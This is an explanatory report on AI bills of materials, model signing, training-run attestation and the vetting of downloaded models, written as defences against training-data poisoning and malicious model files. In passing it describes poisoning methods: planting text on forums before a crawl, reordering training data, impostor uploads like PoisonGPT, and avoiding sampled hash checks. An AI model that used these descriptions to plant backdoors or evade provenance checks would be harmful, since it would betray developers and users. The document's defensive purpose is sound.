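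Publishing training data exposes a developer to criticism that a more secretive competitor avoids. Stability AI named LAION's datasets as the source for early versions of Stable Diffusion. For a 2024 version, it said only that it had used "a wide variety of data", including synthetic and filtered public data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) suggests that growing scrutiny of LAION and AI developers may explain the change. If so, the discovery of the abuse images, which depended on public information about training data, gave developers a reason to withhold such information.

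## What an AI bill of materials records about training data

An AI bill of materials names a model's training datasets and describes their origins. A developer can fill one in without publishing the data, so readers learn which collections were used but can't search the text. On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*, the G7 governments' proposal for what the record should contain.

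### The G7 list

The cybersecurity agencies of Germany, Italy, France, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan issued the document in collaboration with the European Commission. Their experts worked on it from August 2025 to February 2026, led by Italy and Germany. France's agency, ANSSI, describes the document in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) as guidance on what organisations can reasonably expect from an AIBOM, and says the guidance is likely to change as AI develops.

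The list is voluntary, though some countries may require the same information under other rules. It adds to the ordinary SBOM, so a full record would contain both the usual software components and the AI elements.

The agencies group the elements into seven clusters. Metadata covers the record itself, including its author and date. System Level Properties covers the whole product and how data moves through it. The Models cluster and the Datasets Properties cluster contain most of the information relevant to poisoning. Infrastructure covers supporting software and hardware. Security Properties covers protective measures and known vulnerabilities, and Key Performance Indicators covers measurements such as uptime and resistance to manipulation.

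The clusters contain 10, 9, 13, 10, 2, 4 and 2 elements, in that order, for a total of 50. Friedman and Leiserson give the total as 48, but OpenRegTech's *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026), a machine-readable version of the list, also contains 50.

### What the list covers for datasets

The Datasets Properties cluster applies to every dataset used during a model's life, including those used only for testing.

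| Element | What the G7 agencies ask for |
|---|---|
| Name | The name that the dataset's creator gave it |
| Description | Its purpose, such as pretraining, fine-tuning or evaluation, and possibly whether it is public |
| Content | Its subject matter, such as medical records, and its format |
| Identifier | A web address or other unique reference |
| Hash | A hash of the dataset file |
| Provenance | Its sources, creator and collection method, the steps for cleaning and labeling it, and the method of generating any synthetic data |
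| Statistical properties | Figures such as the mean, median and range, where relevant |
| Sensitivity | Whether it includes personal, copyrighted, financial, medical or national-security data |
| Dependency relationship | The software used to create and maintain it, and any dataset from which it largely derives |
| Licence | A link to the licence |

Provenance is the most useful of these elements for investigating poisoning, but the agencies don't specify how detailed it must be. A developer could write "public web pages, filtered for quality" or attach a list of every domain with the number of pages taken from each. Either would fill in the element, but only the list of domains would let an investigator check whether the corpus includes a particular website. The agencies' list also has no element for whether the public can add to or edit a source, which largely determines how easily an outsider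 can plant text there.

The cluster has no element for a dataset's version or date, although the list includes both for models and systems. This is a serious gap, because many datasets change while keeping the same name. Two crawls of the same websites, one in March and one in June, may differ in the pages that an attacker edited in April. A hash can distinguish the two crawls, but only for someone who has a copy of the data or a published hash to compare. A date helps anyone who knows when the planted text went online. Developers can put the date in the name or the provenance entry, but the list has no instruction to do so.

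The dependency relationship can also be interpreted in different ways. OpenRegTech defines it as a link between a model and the datasets used to train or test it, but the G7 agencies did not define it that way. The confusion is understandable because the G7 list has no element expressly for that link. For a product with several models, a record could list every dataset correctly and still not show which datasets were used to train each model.

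### What the list covers for models

A model's lineage also has no element of its own and belongs in the model description, along with capabilities and known limitations. The agencies suggest naming the earlier model used for fine-tuning or distillation, and any known derivative models. Derivatives appear after a model's release, so someone would have to keep updating the record, and the maker of a popular model will not hear about most derivatives.

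The "training properties" element mainly covers training techniques. The agencies' examples include supervised learning, stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. A link to existing documentation is enough. Knowing the techniques may help an investigator judge whether a backdoor could have survived later training, but it doesn't show where the training text came from.

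Two more elements record the model's hash and the hash algorithm used. An author without access to the model file should mark the hash as unknown.

The Metadata cluster includes the author's digital signature, which will no longer match if somebody later alters the record, for example by deleting a dataset from the list. The signature can't show that the list was complete or accurate when the author signed it. Another Metadata element gives the stage at which the author created the record, such as before or after the build. The stage matters more for models than for ordinary software because a tool that examines only the finished weights can't recover the names of the datasets.

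### How CycloneDX and SPDX store the same facts

The G7 list covers what a record should contain, but not its file format. According to CISA, the two formats in wide use are CycloneDX and SPDX. Both began as formats for ordinary software and later added support for models and datasets. CycloneDX calls its AI version an ML-BOM (machine-learning bill of materials), while SPDX has separate AI and Dataset profiles.

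The standards body Ecma International approved CycloneDX 1.6 in June 2024 and scheduled version 1.7 for December 2025. CycloneDX's website still used 1.7 in its examples in August 2026, and version 2.0 is in preparation. SPDX added its AI and Dataset profiles in version 3.0, released in 2024. CISA cites the 2021 edition of SPDX as an international standard, but that edition predates the profiles, so a supplier who follows it has no dedicated fields for training data.

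The table shows where each format stores the facts most relevant to poisoning. It uses the names in the two specifications, without the prefixes that SPDX files add.

| Fact | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| This item is a model | `type`: `machine-learning-model` | `AIPackage` |
| This item is a dataset | `type`: `data` | `DatasetPackage` |
| The model learned from this dataset | `modelCard.modelParameters.datasets` | `trainedOn` relationship |
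| The model's parent | `pedigree.ancestors` | `descendantOf` relationship |
| Training method | `modelCard.modelParameters.approach` | `informationAboutTraining` |
| How the creator collected the data | Free text in `description` | `dataCollectionProcess` |
| Cleaning and filtering | Free text in `description` | `dataPreprocessing` |
| Hash | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` |
| Whether the list is complete | `compositions.aggregate` | `completeness` of a relationship |

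Both formats can link a model to its datasets, which the G7 list doesn't clearly provide for. SPDX also has fields for how data was collected and filtered, but their contents are still free text. A program can find every model with a `trainedOn` link to a named dataset, but it can't reliably find every dataset that includes a particular website, because one author may write "forum posts" where another lists domains.

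A file can also satisfy the format's rules while containing almost nothing. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires every file to give the format's name and the specification version, but even the file's serial number is optional. A valid CycloneDX file may therefore list no datasets, and software that checks only for validity would accept it.

### A worked example

Suppose a small gardening company releases a chatbot model called allotment-helper. The company fine-tuned an open-weight model, harbour-3b, on two datasets. It downloaded plot-questions, a set of 12,000 questions and answers, from a model hub where a volunteer had uploaded it. It made garden-forums itself, by extracting 80,000 posts from a snapshot of the web called webcrawl-2026-03. All these names and figures are invented. In CycloneDX, the central part of the model's entry would look like this:

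```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "allotment-helper",
  "version": "1.0",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "harbour-3b", "version": "1.2" }
    ]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [ { "ref": "plot-questions" }, { "ref": "garden-forums" } ]
    }
  }
}
```

Each `ref` points to that dataset's own entry in the file. The entry for garden-forums would list webcrawl-2026-03 as its ancestor. In SPDX, the company would connect the model to the datasets with two `trainedOn` relationships and to harbour-3b with one `descendantOf` relationship.

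The next table shows the fuller record. Its last column is a rough judgement, based partly on Friedman and Leiserson's statement that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets.

| Entry | Contents | Value in a poisoning case | Often blank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hash | 4be1… | High | Seldom |
| Parent model | harbour-3b, version 1.2, hash 9c07… | High | Sometimes |
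| Parent's training data | Unknown | High | Usually |
| plot-questions: source | Hub address; uploaded by "marigold77" | High | Sometimes |
| plot-questions: version and hash | Copy of 2 April 2026, hash d35a… | High | Often |
| garden-forums: derived from | webcrawl-2026-03 | High | Often |
| garden-forums: filtering | Kept 212 forum domains (list attached); removed duplicates | High | Usually |
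| Crawl dates | 3 to 17 March 2026 | High | Often |
| Training method | Supervised fine-tuning, three passes | Moderate | Sometimes |
| Data sensitivity | Public posts, some with usernames | Low | Sometimes |
| Statistical properties | Average post of 61 words | Low | Often |
| Licences | One for each model and dataset | Low | Seldom |

Suppose the hub announces that marigold77 added poisoned examples to plot-questions on 20 March and removed them on 1 May. The company's copy dates from 2 April, so it contains them. Without the date or the hash, the company would know only that it had used some version of the dataset.

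A date can also rule out a source. If spammers began planting text on gardening forums on 25 March, the company can rule out its crawl snapshot, which ended on 17 March. If they began on 5 March, the attached list would show whether the company used any of the affected forums, but someone would still have to search the posts for the planted text.

The record doesn't help if harbour-3b was already poisoned. The company doesn't know what harbour-3b was trained on and can only mark the entry as unknown. CISA's 2026 rules for ordinary SBOMs distinguish information the author doesn't have from information the author is withholding. If the developer of harbour-3b published its own record but kept its datasets secret, it should mark them as withheld. The distinction is useful because somebody can supply withheld information after an incident, whereas information nobody recorded may be lost.

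### Datasheets and model cards

Developers already describe models and datasets in documents written for people. A model card briefly describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A datasheet explains why and how a dataset's creators collected it, what it contains and what it is suitable for. In principle, the two documents together could contain everything in the worked example.

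A datasheet is written in prose, so it can describe circumstances that have no field in an AIBOM. The AIBOM for plot-questions shows only a username and a hash, but a datasheet might mention that anyone could submit an answer without an account and that one volunteer checked about a tenth of the answers. A reader would then see that an outsider could have poisoned the dataset.

But model cards are written in prose, which is slow to search. A company that uses 300 models can't reread every card whenever someone reports a problem with a dataset. A program could search 300 AIBOMs almost instantly, provided they all used the same identifier for the dataset. Names are unreliable identifiers. Friedman and Leiserson warn that people shorten and reuse the names of both models and datasets, and that a model should never be identified by its name alone.

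The two kinds of document work best together, and both formats can link to outside documentation. The G7 list also lets developers link to a model card instead of filling in some elements. This saves work, but facts that appear only in the linked card are not searchable, and the developer can edit or delete the card after signing the AIBOM. In the worked example, the dataset names and dates therefore belong in the AIBOM, and the explanation of how the volunteer checked the answers belongs in the datasheet.

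### Which fields should be the minimum

Friedman and Leiserson argue that the G7 document doesn't define a minimum. The 2021 SBOM list set a baseline that buyers could ask for and suppliers could meet, but a supplier can leave out any of the G7's elements and still claim to follow the guidance. Some elements are also too vague for two companies to fill in the same way. "Security controls", for example, could include encryption, locks on doors and the curation of training data.

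They also criticise how the agencies produced the list. Software companies, open-source developers and security researchers helped write the original SBOM list in an open process, which encouraged toolmakers to support it, whereas the G7 experts worked among themselves. Friedman led the SBOM work at two US agencies, so he knows the open process well but may also favour it.

Friedman and Leiserson propose a smaller "foundational" set of 18 fields, in addition to a complete SBOM, as a starting point for discussion. The nine fields for each dataset are its name, version or date, location, hash or equivalent, sensitivity, licence, supplier, creator and any supporting documentation. The nine for each model are its name, version, identifiers, hash or equivalent, licence, supplier, original developer, lineage and documentation.

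They want every field to hold information that suppliers can readily obtain, that helps in managing security risks, and that different suppliers would record consistently. They judge that four further facts about datasets are not yet ready for broad standardisation: the original sources of the data, the datasets it derives from, its country of origin, and its history of cleaning and filtering. All four may be useful, but they are often unavailable or hard to express in a standard form.

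For poisoning, this leaves out some of the most valuable information. In the worked example, the foundational fields would still identify the poisoned version of plot-questions, but the company would not have to record which crawl garden-forums came from or which forums it kept. The supplier field wouldn't show this either, because the company made the dataset itself.

The smaller set improves on the G7 list in some respects. It has separate fields for a dataset's version or date and for a model's lineage. It also distinguishes a dataset's supplier from its creator, which matters when someone downloads a copy that a stranger has re-uploaded. The G7 list puts nearly all of a dataset's history into a single provenance element, so the number of elements is a poor indicator of how much detail either list would produce.

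Some practitioners prefer the wider list. CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’* quotes Dmitry Raidman of the security company Cybeats, who estimates that the list covers 80 to 90% of what is needed and calls it "a clear baseline". Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber also welcomed it but questions how easily organisations can implement it. Both men have built tools that generate AIBOMs, so their companies may benefit if the guidance is widely adopted.

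A stronger argument for including difficult fields is that leaving them out makes secrecy less visible. If a form has no field for data sources, a supplier who won't reveal them can still submit a record that looks complete. Friedman and Leiserson largely accept this. They say that a future minimum set of fields shouldn't exclude one just because suppliers often keep that information secret, and that suppliers should record missing facts as "known unknowns". Their draft legislation would have officials consider 21 fields, including all four difficult ones.

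The two sides therefore disagree less than their lists suggest, and mainly about when to require the difficult fields. Requiring them now would produce many blanks and many entries that computers can't compare. Waiting for agreed definitions would leave models released in the meantime with no record of their sources, and developers may not be able to reconstruct one later. A sensible compromise would be to require those fields now but accept "unknown" or "withheld" as an answer, then tighten the definitions as tools improve.

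### What a list of ingredients leaves out

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to use an AIBOM for security. They first designed a long form with ten categories, covering training data, testing, deployment and ethics. Filling it in by hand took too much work to repeat for many models. Many answers relied on statements by the model's publisher that nobody could check, and the researchers couldn't tell from a completed form whether the model was secure.

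They then tried the form on the laboratory's internal AI service and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that Meta had not published or that the researchers couldn't verify. They concluded that each answer should include its source and a level of confidence, and that "Undisclosed by publisher" should be an acceptable answer. They also recommended separate questions for developers, who control the training data, and for organisations that run finished models and usually can't answer questions about that data.

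They objected more broadly that a list of components doesn't show how the components combine to create a weakness. This applies well to poisoning. In the worked example, the parent model and the 12,000 questions might both look harmless in a list, but the danger would lie in what the model learned from a few dozen of those questions.

The researchers instead propose the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, which records the results of automatic tests on the model. Eight of its 41 fields are mandatory, covering the model's identity, licence, file hashes and checks for unsafe file formats. In a trial on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, AIRS blocked a file in an unsafe format and another in which the researchers had changed a single byte.

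AIRS gains this reliability by recording very little about training data. Only one of the 41 fields describes the training data directly, an optional field for the date at which the data ends. There is a recommended field for the parent model but none for the training datasets. A user could confirm from an AIRS report on allotment-helper that they had the genuine file, but the report would not list plot-questions, so it would not help when the hub issued its warning.

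AIRS tests a model's behaviour for signs of contamination instead of listing datasets. One test examines the probabilities a model assigns to passages of text, because models often assign unusually high probabilities to text they were trained on. Nathanson and colleagues measured how well this worked using AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random contaminated case above a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The test scored 0.646 on contaminated data and 0.512 on a control.

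The test caught 50% of the contaminated cases at a setting meant to raise false alarms on 5% of clean ones. But the control scored 26.7% at the same setting, where guessing would score about 5%. With a sample of only 30, both figures could be largely due to chance. The researchers treat the results as a reason to look more closely at a model, not as grounds for accepting or rejecting it.

They also found that AIRS had much more in common with SPDX 3.0 than with CycloneDX 1.6. This overlap is a poor guide to which format is better for training data, because most AIRS fields concern file safety and test results. CycloneDX can already name a model's parent and datasets. Neither format had a dedicated place for backdoor test results, so a supplier who ran such tests would have to attach the results as a separate document.

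## How a bill of materials is tied to the actual training run

The record for allotment-helper, the invented gardening chatbot, names two datasets, but nothing in the file shows that the company trained on them. An employee could have copied an old version number into the record. A dishonest supplier could list a reputable dataset that it never used, or leave out one that it did. Engineers can make such errors harder to hide by using hashes to tie each entry to real files, and digital signatures to tie the whole record to an identifiable person or organisation.

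A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. A program uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. The check fails if somebody has changed the file or signed it with a different private key. An attestation is a signed statement about a step, for example that a company trained a certain model on certain files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends that readers decide whether they trust the signer before they check the signature. If readers discover that a signer made a false claim, they can stop believing its other claims.

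### From the dataset to the signed record

Five steps would tie the record for allotment-helper to the files behind it. First, the company hashes its datasets before training begins. If a dataset has many files, the company can hash each one and then hash the list of results, which gives a single root hash for the whole collection:

*root = H(H(file₁), H(file₂), …, H(fileₙ))*

Changing one character in any file changes the root. Readers must trust the company to hash the files it will actually use. They must also trust the people who supplied those files, because hashing doesn't examine the content.

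Second, the training program records the job, including the hashes of the datasets and the parent model, the settings and the software versions. It should also record the order of the examples, since an attacker can poison a model by rearranging its training data, according to *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* from C2PA, a coalition best known for signed records of where photographs and videos came from. A common format for recording a job is in-toto, which lists the job's input and output files. This step is the weakest of the five because whoever controls the computer could hash one folder and train on another. Readers must trust that person or find somebody independent to do the recording.

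Third, the program hashes the weights as soon as training ends. An insider could alter the model between training and publication, so the Coalition for Secure AI advises producers to sign it as early as possible and to add another attestation when they publish. Readers of the bill of materials still have to trust everyone who could change the files before the first signature.

Fourth, the company signs the AIBOM, the hashes and the job record. Readers now depend on the company to keep its private key secret, and on whoever vouches that the public key belongs to the company.

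Fifth, a user who downloads the model checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed ones. The user must trust the checking software and know whose signature to expect. They can check the weights this way, but a dataset only if they have a copy of it.

If plot-questions contained poisoned examples when the company hashed it, all five steps would still succeed. If the job record is accurate, a valid signature can show that these bytes went into the training run, but not that they were unpoisoned. The table shows how the result depends on when the tampering happens.

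| When the tampering happens | Example | Does a check fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone hashes the data | A spammer posts on a forum before the crawl | No |
| Between hashing and training | An insider replaces a dataset file | Yes, if the training program hashes the files it loads |
| During training | Hidden code adds undeclared examples | Only if an independent recorder notices |
| After the first signature on the weights | A hub alters the model | Yes |
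| In a derivative | A stranger adds a backdoor and signs the result | No, but the signature is the stranger's |

C2PA recommends dataset hashes for confirming that a poisoning attack has not modified a dataset. A hash would reveal changes made after it was computed, such as edits to a finished dataset on a hub. It would not reveal text planted on the web before the dataset was collected, because that text would already be in the data when it was hashed.

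### Signatures on published models

Software developers already had ways to sign programs, but a model may consist of dozens of very large files, and signing each one separately would let people mix files from different versions. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for signing models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signer lists all the files with their hashes and signs the whole list. The signature goes in a separate file, so it works with any model format. A user who needs only some of the files can check those alone.

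Signers can use ordinary keys and certificates or a free service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, signers prove their identity through an existing account and receive a certificate that soon expires, so there is no long-lived key to steal. The format also accepts certificates that signers issue to themselves, although many organisations' security policies discourage these, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. A signature therefore gives users little assurance until they establish who made it.

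Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model hub, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each model just before publication. Its example is Meta's Llama 3.1. Users can check the signature to confirm that they have the copy NVIDIA released, but not to find out what Meta trained it on. NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate for checking signatures from the same service that hosts the models, so a first-time user relies on that service being genuine.

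IBM also signs models in its Granite family and tells users to check that a particular IBM account signed them. HiddenLayer, a security firm that helped write the specification, reports that Google's hub, Kaggle, is adopting it. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures when someone uploads a model to a hub, when a company deploys it, and when a developer uses it to make another model.

Signing protects against a malicious hub altering a model only if users check the signature and know which signer to expect. The Coalition for Secure AI's claim that signing completely eliminates this risk omits those conditions. An impostor who misspells a trusted developer's name, as in the PoisonGPT case, could sign the model with a valid key registered to the misspelled name. The software would confirm that the signature matched that name, and a careless user might take this as proof that the model was genuine.

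These signatures also contain little or nothing about training data. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format, its section for extra information was reserved for future use, and training-data sources were planned but not yet included. The Coalition for Secure AI describes three levels of maturity. An organisation first signs the model's files, then links each model's signature to those of its components, and finally signs structured statements about how it trained the model. Someone investigating poisoned data needs the third level, but most of what NVIDIA describes is at the first.

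### A platform that writes the record

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that generates the AIBOM itself, so developers don't have to be trusted to record their own work. A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and some settings through a restricted interface, and can't run their own code on the platform's machines. A worker program copies the files into an isolated container, trains the model, and records the settings and software environment. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, writes a signed in-toto record, and produces a signed AIBOM in CycloneDX format. Developers can't skip the record-keeping. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the AIBOM or compare a single file with its recorded hash.

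On a computer with one consumer graphics card, producing the AIBOM took 0.39 seconds for a 13-second training job and 0.38 seconds for a 231-second one, so the overhead fell from 3% to less than 0.2%. However, the researchers lengthened the jobs by making more passes over the data and did not report timings for larger datasets. Hashing takes longer as the data grow, so these figures don't show how long the method would take on a web corpus. The AIBOM files stayed small compared with the datasets and models.

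The researchers' threat model covers malicious input files, interference with training, changes to finished files and unauthorised access. Isolated containers limit what a malicious file can do, and hashes expose later changes to models, logs and records. An attacker who broke out of a container could still corrupt training, and one who stole the platform's single signing key could forge records. The researchers claim that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes, but they base this on an analysis of the design and report no results from attempted attacks. Because of the hashes, the claim is plausible for changes to finished files, but it does not extend to poisoning. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned data in a valid format would go undetected, because the platform does not check the data's quality or intent.

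The platform's strictness limits who can use it. It supports only classification and numerical prediction from tables or images, using the machine-learning library TensorFlow. A company that trains language models with its own code could not use it. The design also requires people to trust the platform's operator instead of the developer. The researchers suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

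Hardware can replace some of that trust. Some processors can run a program in an area that the computer's owner cannot tamper with, and produce signed evidence of which program ran. Atlas, a research system, uses this feature in Intel processors to record training. AICert, from Mithril Security, uses a computer's security chip to tie together the dataset hashes, the training settings and the resulting weights. Developers could then run their own code more freely, but readers of the bill of materials would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from such protected areas. The evidence would still show only which data the program read, not whether that data was poisoned.

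### Passing evidence along a chain

Several organisations usually contribute to a model, and none of them sees the whole process. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues propose that each organisation sign a statement about its own part. A dataset's supplier signs its hash, version, source and licence. The developer combines several datasets into a signed pack, and signs a description of the training system that references the pack and the training code. The weights and the finished product each get a signed statement containing the hashes of what went into them. A user can follow these references from a product back to its datasets and confirm that every file still matches its hash.

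The researchers list detecting data poisoning among TAIBOM's uses and describe comparing dataset hashes between training runs. The comparison would show that a dataset had changed, which is useful if an earlier version is known to be good. It would not distinguish an attack from a routine update, or detect poisoned data that was present from the start. The researchers warn that "trusted" in their system doesn't mean "secure", because the chain depends on honest dataset providers and safe signing keys.

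They also leave two problems unsolved. If someone finds poison in a signed dataset, the signatures on every later component remain valid, and TAIBOM has no procedure yet for withdrawing them. Hashing datasets of a petabyte or more is also slow. At one gigabyte per second, a single processor would need about 12 days for a petabyte, although many machines can share the work. Safronov and colleagues suggest hashing only a sample of the blocks that make up a dataset. If an attacker changes *k* blocks, and the sample contains a random share *s* of all blocks, the chance that the sample includes at least one changed block is:

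*P(detected) = 1 − (1 − s)^k*

With a 1% sample of blocks, the chance of detecting 250 altered documents is about 92% if each is in a different block, but 1% if they are all in the same block. An attacker who knew which blocks were in the sample could avoid them. The TAIBOM paper has no measurements of speed or detection.

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements, mostly about software, from a system for secure environments in which researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. Programs inside each job record its software and model before, during and after it runs. The team used these records to rebuild the software in four separate environments with 98.7% fidelity. When the system matched software components to known vulnerabilities, 96.2% of the matches were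 correct, and it found 91.4% of the vulnerabilities it should have found. Checking a record took an analyst 41 minutes instead of 110.

Radanliev and colleagues ran these tests under controlled conditions by replaying representative jobs, and none of the tests involved poisoned data. Their example record contains hashes of the model, the container and the output, but it identifies the training dataset only by a name and a reference number. Somebody could replace the dataset's contents without changing either. The researchers recommend elsewhere in the paper that each version of a dataset have a recorded hash, which would reveal such a change, but their template doesn't include one.

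### Web data that change, and data that nobody may see

A dataset that consists of links is harder to tie to a model, because the files are on other people's websites. C2PA recommends a signed list that pairs each address with the hash of its file. Such lists are large but manageable. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for LAION-5B's 5.8 billion images would take up about 186 gigabytes. Rejecting every file that no longer matches its hash defeats the expired-domain attack.

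The same check also rejects harmless changes. If a website shrinks an image, saves it at a different quality or adds a watermark, the image's hash no longer matches even though the picture looks the same. Web pages change even more often, as sites update dates, menus and advertisements. Strict checking therefore shrinks the dataset over time, and a developer who wants more data has a reason to turn it off. Perceptual hashes, which stay similar when an image changes slightly, would keep more files but would also accept some small malicious changes.

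A hash can preserve an attack if a vandal alters a page just before a dataset's creator hashes it, because the hash will then match only the vandalised version. Anyone who downloads the page after its owner repairs it will find that the hash doesn't match and reject the corrected text.

Two developers who start from the same signed list of links may train on different data, because they download the files at different times, when different files are unavailable. The list's hash shows which links they started with. To tie a model to its training data, each developer has to save and hash the downloaded files that remain after filtering. This is simpler for text from Common Crawl, which distributes saved copies of web pages.

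A developer can keep training data private and still publish a commitment, which is a hash of the data. If an auditor later gets access to the data, they can compare its hash with the published one and detect whether the developer has substituted a cleaner dataset. The developer should add a secret random value to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a record, such as a particular patient's name and diagnosis, hash the guess, and see whether it matches.

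A developer can reveal one record without the others by arranging the records' hashes in a tree. The developer hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, remains. Proving that a record belongs to a collection of *n* records takes about log₂ *n* hashes. For 5.8 billion records, that is 33 hashes, or about one kilobyte. But the developer chooses which records to reveal, and an outsider cannot tell from the root whether the rest contain poison.

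### Proving which data a model learned from

A commitment fixes a dataset but doesn't prove that anyone trained on it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed ways for an auditor to check. The developer gives the auditor the training data in order, the code, the settings and the copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints). The auditor then repeats a few stretches of training between checkpoints and compares the results with the developer's. Repeating the whole run for every model would take a government as much computing power as all the developers combined. The results never match exactly, because small differences in how hardware does arithmetic add up, so the auditor must allow for small mismatches.

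A cheaper test can cover every stretch. Models briefly overfit to whatever text they have just seen, meaning that they predict it better than comparable new text. The researchers measured this for a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, using the penalty (or loss) that training reduces:

*memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d*

In Pythia and GPT-2, two older open models, average memorisation of a batch of text peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then faded. If a developer invents a checkpoint or skips much of the declared data, that peak disappears or shrinks. The checks required as little as 1.3% of the computation used in the original run.

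A dishonest developer could also fake a training history that ends with the right weights, for example by starting from weights already close to the final ones. Choi and colleagues counter this by having developers commit in advance to the random numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the data. Their methods caught every known attack from earlier research, but the researchers have not proved that a new attack would fail.

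The method is poorly suited to finding poison. Choi and colleagues state that any check using much less compute than the original run will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few data points. An attack with 250 documents among billions is a difference that small. The skipped-data test is also a poor fit because it checks for declared examples that were not used in training, whereas a developer hiding an attack would train on undeclared ones. Repeating the right part of the training run might reveal them, unless their effect was too small to distinguish from differences caused by hardware.

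The auditor also has to see the data and the weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier proposal for monitoring large training runs, notes that developers would probably refuse this access. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid this problem because they let someone prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a developer commits to a private dataset and then proves, for every training step, that the examples came from it and that the update followed the agreed rules. To limit the computation, the method trains only a small set of added parameters. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a related way to prove to a user that an answer came from a model trained on data that an authority has approved. The proof would still be valid if the authority had approved a poisoned dataset.

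Proofs that cover all of pretraining remain impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a modest image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years. In the paper's own method, which does not cover the training process, the developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some test passages, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The proof's main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check the result in under half a second.

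The developer commits before seeing the passages, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. But the proof doesn't show which data produced the weights, and it could expose a backdoor only if the auditor's passages happened to include the trigger.

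## How a downloaded model is vetted before use

A valid signature can show that a downloaded model is the one its publisher released, but not that the model is safe. Security agencies and software firms therefore recommend treating a model as untrusted software. A company keeps the model away from its working systems until the model passes a set of checks.

Suppose the gardening company from the earlier example is considering harbour-3b as the parent of its chatbot. An engineer downloads version 1.2 to a quarantine machine, which is isolated from the company's network and holds no passwords or customer data. The engineer pins the version by recording its number and the hash of every file, so nobody later loads a changed file under the same name. After running the checks, the engineer gives the results to someone authorized to reject the model. If that person approves it, the company stores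 its own copy in an internal registry, the only place staff may load models from. The company repeats the process when the developer releases version 1.3.

The most widely endorsed version of this advice is *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published in October 2025. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States helped revise and expand it in March 2026 (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The guidance advises organisations to treat everything from the web as untrusted, prefer models whose AIBOMs list their training sources, and keep a registry of the specific versions they have verified, tested and approved. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the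 revision added quarantine and testing, but this advice applies to datasets. Security teams could easily extend it to models, since they already isolate other untrusted software while they test it.

Google engineers have proposed applying another software framework, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), to models. SLSA grades software by the strength of the evidence about how its producer built it. For a model, that evidence would be a signed record of the training run, but that record would not reveal poisoned data.

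### Scanning files for malicious code

A file scanner reads a model's files without loading the model and looks for instructions that could run commands on the computer. Most scanners concentrate on pickle files, which are still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM had published some of these files.

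*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) compared scanners on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. ModelScan missed nine of the malicious files (11%), and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed five (6%). Each scanner wrongly flagged 16 of the harmless files (6%).

The scanners did worse on newly published models. Ali and Case examined 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs over six weeks in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One contained code that gave an attacker remote control of the computer, and it was downloaded 108 times in the three days before they detected it. ModelScan caught 29% of the 41 and PickleScan caught 56%. Two other scanners, Fickling and ModelAudit, caught 80% and 93%. The researchers found the 41 with their own tool, so the count leaves out any malicious models it missed.

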